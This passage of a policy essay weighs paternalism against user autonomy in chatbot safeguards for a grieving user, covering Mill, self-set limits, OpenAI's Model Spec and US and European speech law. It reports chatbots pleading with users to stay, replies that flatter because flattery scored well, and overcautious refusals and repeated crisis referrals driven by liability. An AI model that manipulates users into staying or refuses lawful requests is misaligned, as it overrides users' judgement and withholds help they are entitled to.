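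There is good evidence that chatbots can influence users' wish to keep talking, including experiments by Kirk and colleagues on warmer models and by De Freitas and colleagues on manipulative farewells. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where it could undermine users' judgement about beliefs, values or actions, and concluded that the potential for this appeared to be increasing. If a chatbot begs the woman to stay, her staying is poor evidence of what she wants.

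However, outside influences shape every preference. A kind friend would also make her want to talk longer, and nobody would call that wish involuntary. Dworkin's test for hidden influences also helps here. She would probably resent learning that the chatbot's pleading was a tactic to keep her online, but might not mind learning that its makers had trained it to be kind.

Even when a chatbot's influence is objectionable, the obvious remedy is to remove that influence. A company that makes its chatbot plead with users to stay, then locks them out for staying, restricts them for behavior its own design encouraged. It could stop the pleading without judging anyone's competence. A stronger attachment also doesn't prove harm. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth had no effect on mental health over a month, but they didn't specifically study bereaved people, so this woman could fare better or worse.

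### The case for leaving her alone

Her messages contain many of the words a distress classifier flags, so a false positive is likely. She can dismiss an unneeded reminder in a second, but an unneeded lockout takes away the hour she had been waiting for all day.

An intervention may also carry a stigma. If the chatbot treats ordinary mourning as an emergency, she may conclude that there is something wrong with her and stop talking about her father to anyone. This is plausible, but researchers have not measured how often it happens. The objection is also mainly to the wording, since a notice that she has been writing for 90 minutes implies nothing about her mental health.

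The most serious drawback is that she loses support. Her friends are asleep and may have heard the stories already. The trials that compared an AI companion with a journal, or took AI away for two weeks, suggest that such support helps less than it seems to, but neither studied bereavement. A company that takes the chatbot away from her at midnight is guessing that something better will replace it.

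Mill held that a person's own way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", even if another way would be better in itself. Dworkin points out that this affects how we measure the benefits of interfering. If being respected as an independent person is part of what makes a user's life go well, she could sleep more after a chatbot locks her out and still be worse off.

In *Paternalism* (1972), Dworkin found two arguments in Mill against interfering with people for their own good, both of which allow exceptions. The first is that people usually judge their own interests better than others do, so interference tends to do more harm than good. This is only a presumption, which evidence can overturn in particular cases. The second is that free choice is valuable in itself, but this still allows some interference to protect a person's ability to choose later. Mill would not let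 people sell themselves into slavery, because that choice would end their freedom.

Suicide also ends every later choice, so delaying it can protect the freedom that Mill valued. On the night she writes about joining her father, a company can easily justify asking her directly about suicide, giving her a crisis line and perhaps switching her to another model, if it tells her so. It can't justify a lockout, which would interrupt the conversation without making her any safer. On an ordinary night, it can justify at most a break reminder that she can turn off.

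### Limits people set for themselves

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Philosophers call this self-binding, and it is not paternalistic under Dworkin's definition because the person has consented. It also has a firmer basis than Dworkin's argument about suicide, which relies on what people would agree to if asked.

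Thaler and Sunstein describe a mild form of self-binding called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees commit part of their future pay rises to a pension. Similarly, an adult who names a trusted contact in ChatGPT decides while well what should happen in a crisis. ChatGPT for Teens offers Quiet Hours to teenagers and their parents, and this feature would also be self-binding if adults could set it for themselves.

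Suppose a woman decides on Sunday afternoon that her late nights with a chatbot are wearing her out, and sets it to close at midnight. At ten past twelve on Wednesday night, she wants it back. There are good reasons to favour the choice she made on Sunday. She made it freely and with a clear head, and the tiredness and longing she feels on Wednesday are what she meant to guard against.

Now suppose that Wednesday is her father's birthday, which she had not thought about on Sunday, and that this is the reason for her new wish. Or she may have decided for good that she would rather be tired. A past choice deserves priority over a passing temptation that the person foresaw, but not over new information or a lasting change in what she values.

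Software can't reliably tell these cases apart, and a company that tried would again be judging what she really wants. A delay avoids much of the problem. She could cancel the limit at any time, but the cancellation would take effect the following evening. A wish that lasts until the next day is less likely to be a passing one. She could also allow herself two exceptions a month for nights like the birthday. No such setting should block access to crisis help. Each limit should expire after a few weeks unless she renews it, so that an old decision doesn't bind her indefinitely.

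Self-imposed limits help only people who want them, and the people most attached to a chatbot may be the least willing to set them. But an adult who refuses to set a limit is also making a choice, and the refusal alone is not evidence that she cannot judge her own interests.

### What OpenAI has promised adults

In a September 2025 OpenAI post, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company's internal phrase was "Treat our adult users like adults". As an example, he wrote that ChatGPT should not give instructions for suicide by default, but should help an adult write a story in which a character commits suicide. For teenagers, however, OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom.

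Altman's promise resembles Mill's principle but is weaker. OpenAI would extend freedom as far as possible "without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". Mill would have restricted freedom only to prevent harm to others. The harm in Altman's wording could also include harm to the user, so his promise does not rule out paternalism.

In October 2025, Altman defended plans to allow erotic content for adults by writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). According to Futurism, he added that the company would treat people in a mental health crisis very differently from other users. This position comes close to soft paternalism, with freedom as the rule and an exception for impaired judgement. But how narrow the exception is depends on the system that decides who is in crisis. By then, ChatGPT's hidden rerouting already covered "sensitive and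 emotional topics", which would include most of what the grieving woman writes.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gave human agency a more formal place by making it one of five values for the company's models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that valuing human agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". The other values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care.

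*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the example of someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. According to the spec, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse".

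For the grieving woman, this would allow the chatbot to mention that she has seemed exhausted all week and ask whether she would rather write earlier in the evening, but not to become colder because it expects her to be grateful in a year. It also explains how self-binding differs from a company's good intentions. She chose a limit on Sunday, whereas the company only predicts that she would have wanted one.

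How well this works in difficult cases is uncertain. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach the model what to do when values conflict. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the spec. The spec also covers how the model should behave, not the routers, timers and lockouts in the software around it. OpenAI could therefore train a model that respected the woman's decisions perfectly and still switch her to a different model whenever she mentioned her father.

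### Control over a chatbot's warmth

Users want something more specific than protection or freedom. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 US adults about empathy and privacy for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026). Participants described empathy as a mixture of understanding, resonating with someone's feelings, caring, expressing and helping. Most thought chatbots could not resonate or care as people do. They still disclosed more than they otherwise would have, because the chatbot seemed to understand their situation and was helpful.

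They wanted more control over when and how a chatbot expresses empathy, and different people wanted different amounts. With such a setting, the grieving woman could keep a chatbot that remembers her father's stories but ask it not to write as though it shared her loss. That would address a known cause of attachment, and she would make the change herself.

The study is small, and it recruited only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot. Its interviews show what they asked for, but not whether they would use the setting or benefit from it. Some lonely users would presumably turn the warmth up. Under soft paternalism, a company could tell them what the research on attachment has found, but if they understood it and still wanted a warmer chatbot, the company would have to respect their choice.

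### Scoring autonomy with a formula

Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, tried to turn respect for autonomy into something a model can optimise. Their system writes several possible replies, scores each one and sends the reply with the highest total:

U = 1.00·A − 1.00·D − 1.25·C + 0.35·S

Four small language models score the reply from 1 to 5 on how far it supports the user's autonomy (A), its risk of encouraging dependency (D), its risk of coercion (C), and how supportive it is (S). Coercion has the largest weight, so pressuring someone for their own good lowers the total sharply.

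Suppose the woman writes that she can't sleep without telling the chatbot about her day. The chatbot could reply that it will be there every night for as long as she needs. If this reply scores 3 for autonomy, 4 for dependency, 1 for coercion and 5 for support, its total is −0.5. The chatbot could instead ask what she would have told her father and who else might enjoy hearing it. If that reply scores 4, 2, 1 and 3, its total is 1.8, so it ranks higher. The first reply would rank higher if the weight for support were above 1.5 instead of 0.35. Manir and Oates set the weights by hand, so the formula does not establish how much comfort is worth a given risk of dependency.

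The system also keeps a file on the user's goals, boundaries, preferences, commitments, stress and vulnerability. It uses this file to calculate a "care signal" between 0 and 1 that estimates how vulnerable the user is. A higher signal makes one of the five candidate replies more cautious by making the model's word choices less random. In tests, the signal correlated at 0.67 with the vulnerability recorded in the test data, so it accounted for a little under half of the variation.

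Manir and Oates built the system on a small open model and trained it with invented conversations. They used 200 more invented examples to compare it with the same model without the care signal or the selection step. The last column below shows the weighted difference between the two versions.

| Average score | Ordinary model | Full system | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy support | 3.791 | 3.811 | +0.02 |
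| Dependency risk | 2.327 | 2.301 | +0.03 |
| Coercion risk | 2.053 | 1.891 | +0.20 |
| Supportiveness | 3.615 | 3.615 | 0 |
| Total (U) | 0.162 | 0.412 | +0.25 |

About four-fifths of the improvement came from less coercive replies, while support for autonomy hardly changed. The gain is also small relative to the formula's possible range of −9.9 to 4.5. A more common training method, which teaches the model to prefer higher-scoring replies, produced a gain of 0.18.

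It is unclear how much the care signal contributes. The cautious reply alone scored −0.15, worse than the ordinary model. When the researchers removed the care signal but kept the selection step, the total was 0.025, also worse than the ordinary model. The second result is hard to explain, because choosing the best of several replies should rarely score lower than taking an ordinary one.

The same four scoring models chose and graded the replies, so the total score could rise even if the models measured autonomy incorrectly. The check against human judgement was very limited. One person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the full system's reply in 14. Chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable about a quarter of the time. Manir and Oates also scored replies to ten real conversations, but only replies from the ordinary model.

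Because the formula adds autonomy to other benefits, enough of one can make up for a loss of the other. Followers of Immanuel Kant reject that exchange because they think we must always respect a person's rational choices, whatever good we could do by overriding them. The formula also scores only the text of a reply, so if a company silently replaced the woman's chosen model with another that wrote an equally good answer, her autonomy score would stay the same.

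## Freedom of expression and mandatory safeguards

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what governments, but not private companies, may do about speech. For example, OpenAI can switch a grieving woman to a more cautious model without asking anyone, but if a state required the switch, she and OpenAI could each argue in court that the law restricted speech.

The user wants to write freely and receive answers, the company wants to decide what its chatbot writes, and the state wants to protect people's health, especially children's. These interests can conflict in more than one way. A company that reroutes messages without telling the user puts its own freedom ahead of the user's interests. A law requiring a label on every rerouted reply would inform the user, but it would also dictate some of the company's words.

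### Private rules and government rules

In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the private nonprofit that ran Manhattan's public-access channels had suspended two television producers, who sued. The Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment did not bind the nonprofit, even though the channels were meant for the public. A ChatGPT user whose message is rerouted has an even weaker First Amendment claim against OpenAI. If OpenAI misdescribed what she was paying for, she might have a claim under consumer law, but not one about free speech.

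A chatbot company may have a constitutional right to reroute conversations. Texas and Florida passed laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts, and NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back to lower courts, but a majority wrote that the First Amendment protects platforms' editorial choices. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, reports that the Florida judge repeated that point in June 2026 while sending the case to trial. A written policy on how a chatbot should answer someone who mentions suicide looks like a similar editorial choice.

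A company's choice of safeguards is no longer private if officials force it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them into it. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about flattering and delusional replies. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorneys general asked for permanent on-screen warnings and the recall of any chatbot that a company could not stop from giving dangerous replies. If such a letter amounted to a threat, users could challenge the officials, but they would have to show that they lost a lawful conversation because of official pressure and not the company's own judgement.

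Whether a law that restricts speech survives in court often depends on how closely the court examines it. Under strict scrutiny, the state must have a compelling reason and no less restrictive way of acting on it, and most laws fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, the reason need only be important, and the law may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to rules that single out a subject, such as suicide, and intermediate scrutiny to rules that apply regardless of subject.

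### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

These tests apply only if a chatbot's replies are speech or someone has a right to receive them. The best-known ruling on the question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following a romantic relationship with one of its chatbots. The company asked the court to dismiss the case and, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects.

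On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. Futurism quotes her finding that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She left open whether they could be speech, and the Associated Press reports that she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output.

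FIRE, a free speech group, criticises the judge's analysis as cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and notes that a company has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The case then settled. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, so the question is still open.

One argument against protecting chatbot output as speech is that nobody decided what the chatbot would write. In her separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that software applying a person's rule expresses that person's views, but that this is less true when a language model makes the judgement. The Assembly committee's staff cite several scholars with similar views and conclude that, until a court with authority decides otherwise, a state may stop an AI that is "operating on its own".

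This argument is stronger for some replies than for others. Legal scholar Eugene Volokh and his coauthors, whom the committee also cites, accept that people who carefully shape a model's output to reflect their own views may be speaking through it. OpenAI writes detailed policies on suicide and trains its models to follow them, so there is a fairly good case that a careful reply in a crisis is the company's expression. The case is weaker for a reply that flatters the user because flattery scored well in training.

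A stronger argument for protection is based on the reader's right to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. A chatbot's user can make the same argument even if the software has no rights. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, a FIRE lawyer named Branum warns that without protection, a government could forbid chatbots to recognise more than two genders. That risk is a good reason to protect at least the user's access to ideas.

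Free-speech protection for chatbot output would make lawsuits over deaths harder to win. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that it would probably defeat most claims, including negligence, unless the family could meet the demanding test for incitement. That argument may overstate the effect, because courts do not protect everything people say to someone who is suicidal. In 2019, Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had urged her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. In 2014, Minnesota's highest court ruled that the state could punish assisting a suicide but not merely encouraging or advising one. If a court treated a chatbot's words like a person's, instructions on method would probably be easier to punish than agreement with a user's despair.

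### Required notices

An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that the state could require him to disclose that they might. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require advertisers to include purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services to prevent deception, if the requirement is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

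*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited that rule. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no licence. The Supreme Court found, by five votes to four, that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The first notice was about the state's services, not the centres' own, and abortion was a controversial subject. The second was factual, but California had not shown that it was needed, and centres might have had to print it in as many as 13 languages. A lower court later barred the state from enforcing the law.

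A notice that a chatbot is not human is the easiest requirement to defend, because it is a fact about the company's own product and can prevent deception. A label naming the model that wrote a reply would have the same advantage. New York's statement that a companion cannot feel human emotion is slightly harder to defend, since philosophers disagree about machine feelings, although few would claim that today's chatbots have *human* ones. A suggestion to take a break is advice rather than fact, so it does not fit *Zauderer* well. A crisis referral resembles the first notice in *NIFLA* because it advertises someone else's service, but suicide helplines are much less controversial than abortion.

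The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) examined notices in a bill almost identical to the June version of Adam's Law. Committee staff treated the notices as commercial speech, which gets less protection, and considered the burden minimal. However, the cases they relied on concerned advertising. A court might decide that a conversation about grief is not commercial speech and examine a mandatory interruption of it more strictly.

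Mandatory health warnings have fared worse in court than mandatory factual disclosures. On 6 November 2025, a federal judge blocked a Colorado rule requiring social media companies to tell minors how their platforms affect health (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). The judge applied strict scrutiny (Mealey's, *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute*, 2025). NetChoice has since challenged mental health labels in California and New York. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that NetChoice relies on the Colorado ruling and objects to making companies voice "the state's preferred message".

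A state would take a much bigger legal risk by requiring chatbots to warn that long sessions cause loneliness than by requiring them to disclose that they are AI. It would also struggle to prove that the warning was factual, because the research shows so little about session length.

### Age checks

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas requirement for age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that states may keep such material from children and that adults have no right to see it without proving their age. It therefore considered the burden on adults incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law made it harder for adults to reach speech they have a constitutional right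 to see.

The majority's reasoning depends on minors having no right to see the material, which is not true of most of what a general chatbot writes. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to minors because children have free speech rights and a state cannot create new categories of forbidden ideas for them.

Lower courts disagree about how broadly *Paxton* applies. In June 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Ohio in a case about its social media restrictions for minors. Masnick strongly criticises the decision and sees it as a sign that courts are extending *Paxton* beyond pornography. The same month, a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rule but kept a requirement to give parents a dashboard for monitoring a child's posts and messages, according to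 MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

In December 2025, a federal judge blocked a Texas law requiring app stores to check users' ages. According to Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025), the judge acknowledged suicides after chatbot conversations but held that even a compelling concern did not override the First Amendment. Texas appealed the same day.

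California's device signal should be easier to defend than an identity check, because it requires almost nothing of an adult user. New York's position is weaker because adults who skip the age check lose a chatbot's opinions and its use of personal details from earlier sessions, and neither is the kind of material that a state could keep from teenagers under *Paxton*. New York could reply that its law restricts features rather than ideas, but that would be hard to argue about a ban on opinions.

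### Time limits and addictive features

The closest precedents for time limits come from social media. California's SB 976 bars platforms from showing minors personalised "addictive feeds" without parental consent and limits a minor's default feed to one hour a day. In September 2025, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected most of NetChoice's challenge to the law but blocked a rule about hiding "like" counts. Meta, TikTok and YouTube then sued separately.

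Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's feed rules on 5 August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that he accepted that *Moody* protects moderation but thought personalisation was different. In his view, a company makes a moral judgement when it bans self-harm content, but not when it shows cat videos because software predicts the user will watch them. He called such a feed "merely a mirror" of the user's interests.

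That distinction would give states more room to regulate chatbot replies tuned to keep someone talking than replies written to follow a policy. A rule against chatbots begging users to stay would be relatively safe from a free-speech challenge. But a court may find the mirror comparison less convincing for chatbots, because a flattering answer still contains sentences and ideas, whereas a feed only arranges other people's posts.

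Virginia's law limited under-16s to one hour a day on each social media app unless a parent changed the limit. A federal judge blocked the law in late February 2026, according to Bissell's *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*. Virginia's limit closed the whole app, including news and messages from friends, whereas California's cap affects one kind of feed. The time limits in Adam's Law are closer to Virginia's because they end every conversation, whether it is about homework, religion or abuse. Like both laws, Adam's Law lets a parent lift the limit, which makes it easier to defend.

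More rulings are pending. *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Meta, Google and TikTok filed three suits in early November against a Californian ban on infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations for under-16s, due to start in January. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) describes a similar challenge to New York's SAFE for Kids Act.

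### Challenges to AI laws in late 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged a companion chatbot law in court. The nearest cases are lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In April, it sued Colorado over a law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, arguing that the state was restricting how developers design their models and compelling speech on contentious issues (Insurance Journal, 2026).

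In July, xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on software that makes fake nude images of real people. *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) describes the case as a possible test of states' power over AI. In September, a judge refused to block the ban. The judge stressed the state's interest in protecting the public from sexualised images, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. That reasoning offers little guidance on chatbot conversations, which usually harm no one outside the chat.

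The federal government could also bring a case. ABA Journal reports that a December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

The lack of lawsuits does not prove that the chatbot laws are constitutional. California's current duties are light, and its stricter ones, which OpenAI supported, do not begin until July 2027. New York's restrictions start on 1 January, so companies that want to block them have a reason to sue soon.

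### How liability can silence lawful conversations

A vague duty can restrict more speech than the legislature intended. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. A cautious bookseller would sell only books they had read, so customers would lose access to lawful books too.

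Arkansas's Act 901 barred social media companies from using any design that they knew, or should have known, would cause a user to attempt suicide, develop an eating disorder, buy illegal drugs or become addicted to the platform, according to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules* reports that a judge blocked the law in December 2025 as a content-based restriction.

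Another Arkansas law, Act 900, required platforms to "ensure" that they did not evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviour in minors, including through bots that appear human. A company cannot know in advance which reply will start a compulsive habit in a particular child. *Court Enjoins Another Arkansas Segregate-and-Suppress Law* (2026), a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, reports that a judge found the provision too vague to enforce, partly because a platform would be liable however careful it had been.

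The threat of damages pushes chatbot operators further toward excessive caution. JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546* notes that people harmed by a breach of Oregon's chatbot law can claim $1,000 per violation, but that the law does not define a violation. If every message counts as one, a single user's claim could reach tens of thousands of dollars.

A simple calculation shows the effect. A company that considers only its own money will answer a message if

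b > q·L

where b is what it earns from answering, q is the chance that a court will treat the answer as a violation, and L is the cost if it does. If an answer earns one cent and a violation costs $1,000, answering pays only when the chance is below one in 100,000. At New York's maximum penalty of $25,000, it has to be below one in 2.5 million. The value of the answer to the user is not in the formula. It might be enormous to a woman asking whether what her husband did was rape, but the company still earns one cent.

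Companies lose customers when their chatbots refuse requests, and some laws penalise companies for ignoring a user in crisis. But rerouting or a scripted referral costs little and looks responsible in court, so a company worried about lawsuits will tend to use both too often. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most claims over what their users post, but it probably does not cover text that a company's own chatbot writes.

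The clearest evidence that this happens comes from another industry. In March 2018, Congress passed FOSTA, which exposed websites to liability for promoting or facilitating prostitution. Within days, Craigslist closed its personal ads in the United States, including those from people looking for ordinary dates, and said it could not take the risk.

Some evidence suggests that legal pressure has made chatbots more restrictive. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) describes growing legal pressure on the industry, and by then Meta and Character.AI had both barred minors from their AI characters. OpenAI announced rerouting about a week after the Raines sued. Gemini has refused to give suicide statistics. But these companies also had safety and reputational reasons to act, and nobody seems to have measured whether liability made chatbots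 refuse lawful questions about suicide, sex, grief or abuse more often. Researchers could test this by sending the same questions from different states before and after a law takes effect.

But there is also evidence that being sued has not made OpenAI avoid the subjects of sex and suicide altogether. Less than two months after the Raine suit, Altman announced plans to allow erotic content for adults, and later versions of GPT-5 answered every very low-risk question about suicide in the tests by Stamatis and colleagues.

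Clear duties put less pressure on chatbot providers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee contrasts plain prohibitions, such as a ban on product advertisements during a child's chat, with duties that depend on whether something might be detrimental to a child. In 2026, the Ninth Circuit kept parts of California's children's design code blocked because duties of the second kind were too vague. Texas bans AI that encourages self-harm only if someone intentionally develops or deploys it for that purpose, so the ban doesn't cover honest mistakes.

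A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it follows a defined procedure, even if a conversation ends badly. If showing a crisis line were enough to qualify, companies would have a strong incentive to have their chatbots repeat the number to someone who had refused it ten times, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did. A better safe harbour would also protect good-faith answers to lawful questions, so that explaining what a counsellor must report would be no riskier for the company than refusing to discuss it.

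In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or posing other dangers. No developer can rule out that capability in a language model, and Newsom warned that the bill might unintentionally ban minors from using such chatbots. Adam's Law instead lists specific settings and calls for reasonable measures.

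### Civil liberties objections and child safety groups' answers

Some proposals restrict users because of what they write. A New York bill, S 5668, would shut certain companion chatbots down for 24 hours whenever they detected possible self-harm. A California bill that was before the state Senate in June 2026 would have imposed a 20-minute pause after a credible sign of crisis. FIRE objects to the New York bill, and its objection is convincing on both free speech and safety grounds, because a person who loses the chatbot for a day after mentioning suicide learns not to mention it again.

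A broader objection is that laws written to protect vulnerable people restrict everyone. Calvert (2026) makes this case against Arkansas's Act 901 in *Denying Everyone's Access to Lawful Speech to Protect a Vulnerable Few*. Business groups opposing California's AB 2023, a children's bill, complained that some of its duties referred to "users" and so might cover adults. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* adds that the laws in Oregon and Washington may reach chatbots not designed as companions. Adults therefore have good reason to watch how legislators define the users and chatbots covered, even in laws about children.

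The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that California's ban on addictive features was broad enough to keep teenagers off social media altogether, Lecher reports. New chatbot laws could have the same effect if companies respond by excluding minors.

Supporters of the child safety bills answer that a chatbot is a product as well as a source of ideas. The Los Angeles school district argued that children may believe a chatbot has humanlike knowledge and authority and follow harmful advice. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to companies treating children as "data points in someone else's business model". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added that much of what the state wants to stop, such as encouraging a child to self-harm, could make an adult criminally or civilly liable.

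This answer is persuasive for bans on encouraging self-harm, manipulative farewells and settings such as late-night notifications, because such bans don't deprive children of any worthwhile information. It does not justify keeping children from asking about sex or abuse, or making adults prove their age before they can hear an opinion. The two camps disagree most about time limits, which cut off access to all ideas rather than particular ones.

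### The European approach

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including the United Kingdom, protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. Unlike the First Amendment, it sets out when a state may restrict that freedom. The law must be clear enough that people can foresee its effects, must serve a listed aim such as protecting health, morals or other people's rights, and must be necessary in a democratic society. Courts therefore focus more on whether a law's benefits justify the restriction than on which category the law falls into.

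The age of the audience can strongly affect whether a restriction on speech is lawful. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's seizure of copies of a book for schoolchildren that included frank advice about sex, even though it said Article 10 also protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". In *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v. Ireland* (1992), it ruled against an Irish order that stopped counsellors from telling pregnant women about abortion clinics abroad. The court found the order too broad, partly because it applied regardless of a woman's age, health or reasons for seeking counselling. A law that made chatbots refuse all questions about suicide methods, including those from a nurse or a novelist, might fail for the same reason.

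Article 10 is also mainly a limit on states. In *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights held that campaigners had no right to collect signatures in a private shopping centre, because they had other ways to reach the public. European users who object to rerouting would get a similar answer if they could use another chatbot. However, the court said a state might have to step in when private control prevents any effective exercise of the right.

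The European Union regulates chatbots directly through its AI Act. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit weaknesses linked to age or disability, to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty covers adults and children but does not require a reminder every three hours.

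The EU's Digital Services Act was written for online platforms and search engines, so it applies most clearly to chatbots that search the web. The largest services must assess and reduce risks to users' mental wellbeing and to freedom of expression. A company covered by these duties would have to treat excessive refusals as a risk, which no US chatbot law described here requires.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers only some chatbots. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that the Act covers services where users can share chatbots they have made, tools that search several websites, and services that generate pornography. A private chatbot that did none of these things fell outside the Act, and ministers have since promised to close this gap. Services covered by the Act must keep children away from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but must also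 have particular regard to users' freedom of expression.

The original bill would also have made the largest platforms address legal but harmful material seen by adults. The government dropped that requirement in November 2022 after critics warned that platforms would remove lawful speech. The final Act instead requires those platforms to give adults optional tools to filter out material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

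## How to judge whether a safeguard is proportionate

European judges decide whether a restriction on speech is necessary largely by asking whether it is proportionate. This test binds governments rather than companies, but it also suits product decisions.

### The four steps

Courts word the proportionality test differently, but the UK Supreme Court gave an influential version in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), a case about a Treasury order that shut an Iranian bank out of London's financial markets. Under this version, a measure that limits someone's rights must have a legitimate aim that is important enough to justify some restriction. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it helps achieve the aim, and necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work about as well. The last step is balance, which requires the good the measure does to outweigh the harm to the people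 it restricts.

Suppose a company closes the chat at midnight for anyone whose messages suggest distress. Protecting users' health is a legitimate aim, but protecting the company from lawsuits would not be enough. The lockout is unsuitable if people lie awake or open another app instead. It is unnecessary if a reminder would get as many people to bed. Anyone judging the lockout needs to weigh the extra sleep against the lost conversation only if it passes both tests.

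Some disputes can therefore be settled without weighing a safeguard's benefits against its harms. If a small label on a rerouted reply does no harm, a visible switch protects users as well as a silent one. The silent switch is then unnecessary, and there is no need to decide whether its protection justifies being less honest with users.

The main criticism of the test is about its last step, which weighs unlike interests against each other. US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia once compared this kind of weighing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis argued in 2009 that the language of weighing makes moral choices look like measurements. For example, two people could agree on every fact about alerts to parents and still disagree about whether the alerts are justified, because one cares more about a teenager's privacy.

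Defenders of the test can reply that somebody has to make the choice anyway, and that the test at least shows where the value judgement comes in. This reply is good only if the people using the test state how much weight they give to each side, which a little arithmetic can require them to do.

### A break-even rule

Let q be the share of a safeguard's triggers that are correct, B the average benefit of a correct trigger and C the average cost of a mistaken one. The safeguard does more good than harm if q·B is greater than (1−q)·C, which is the same as

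B / C > (1−q) / q

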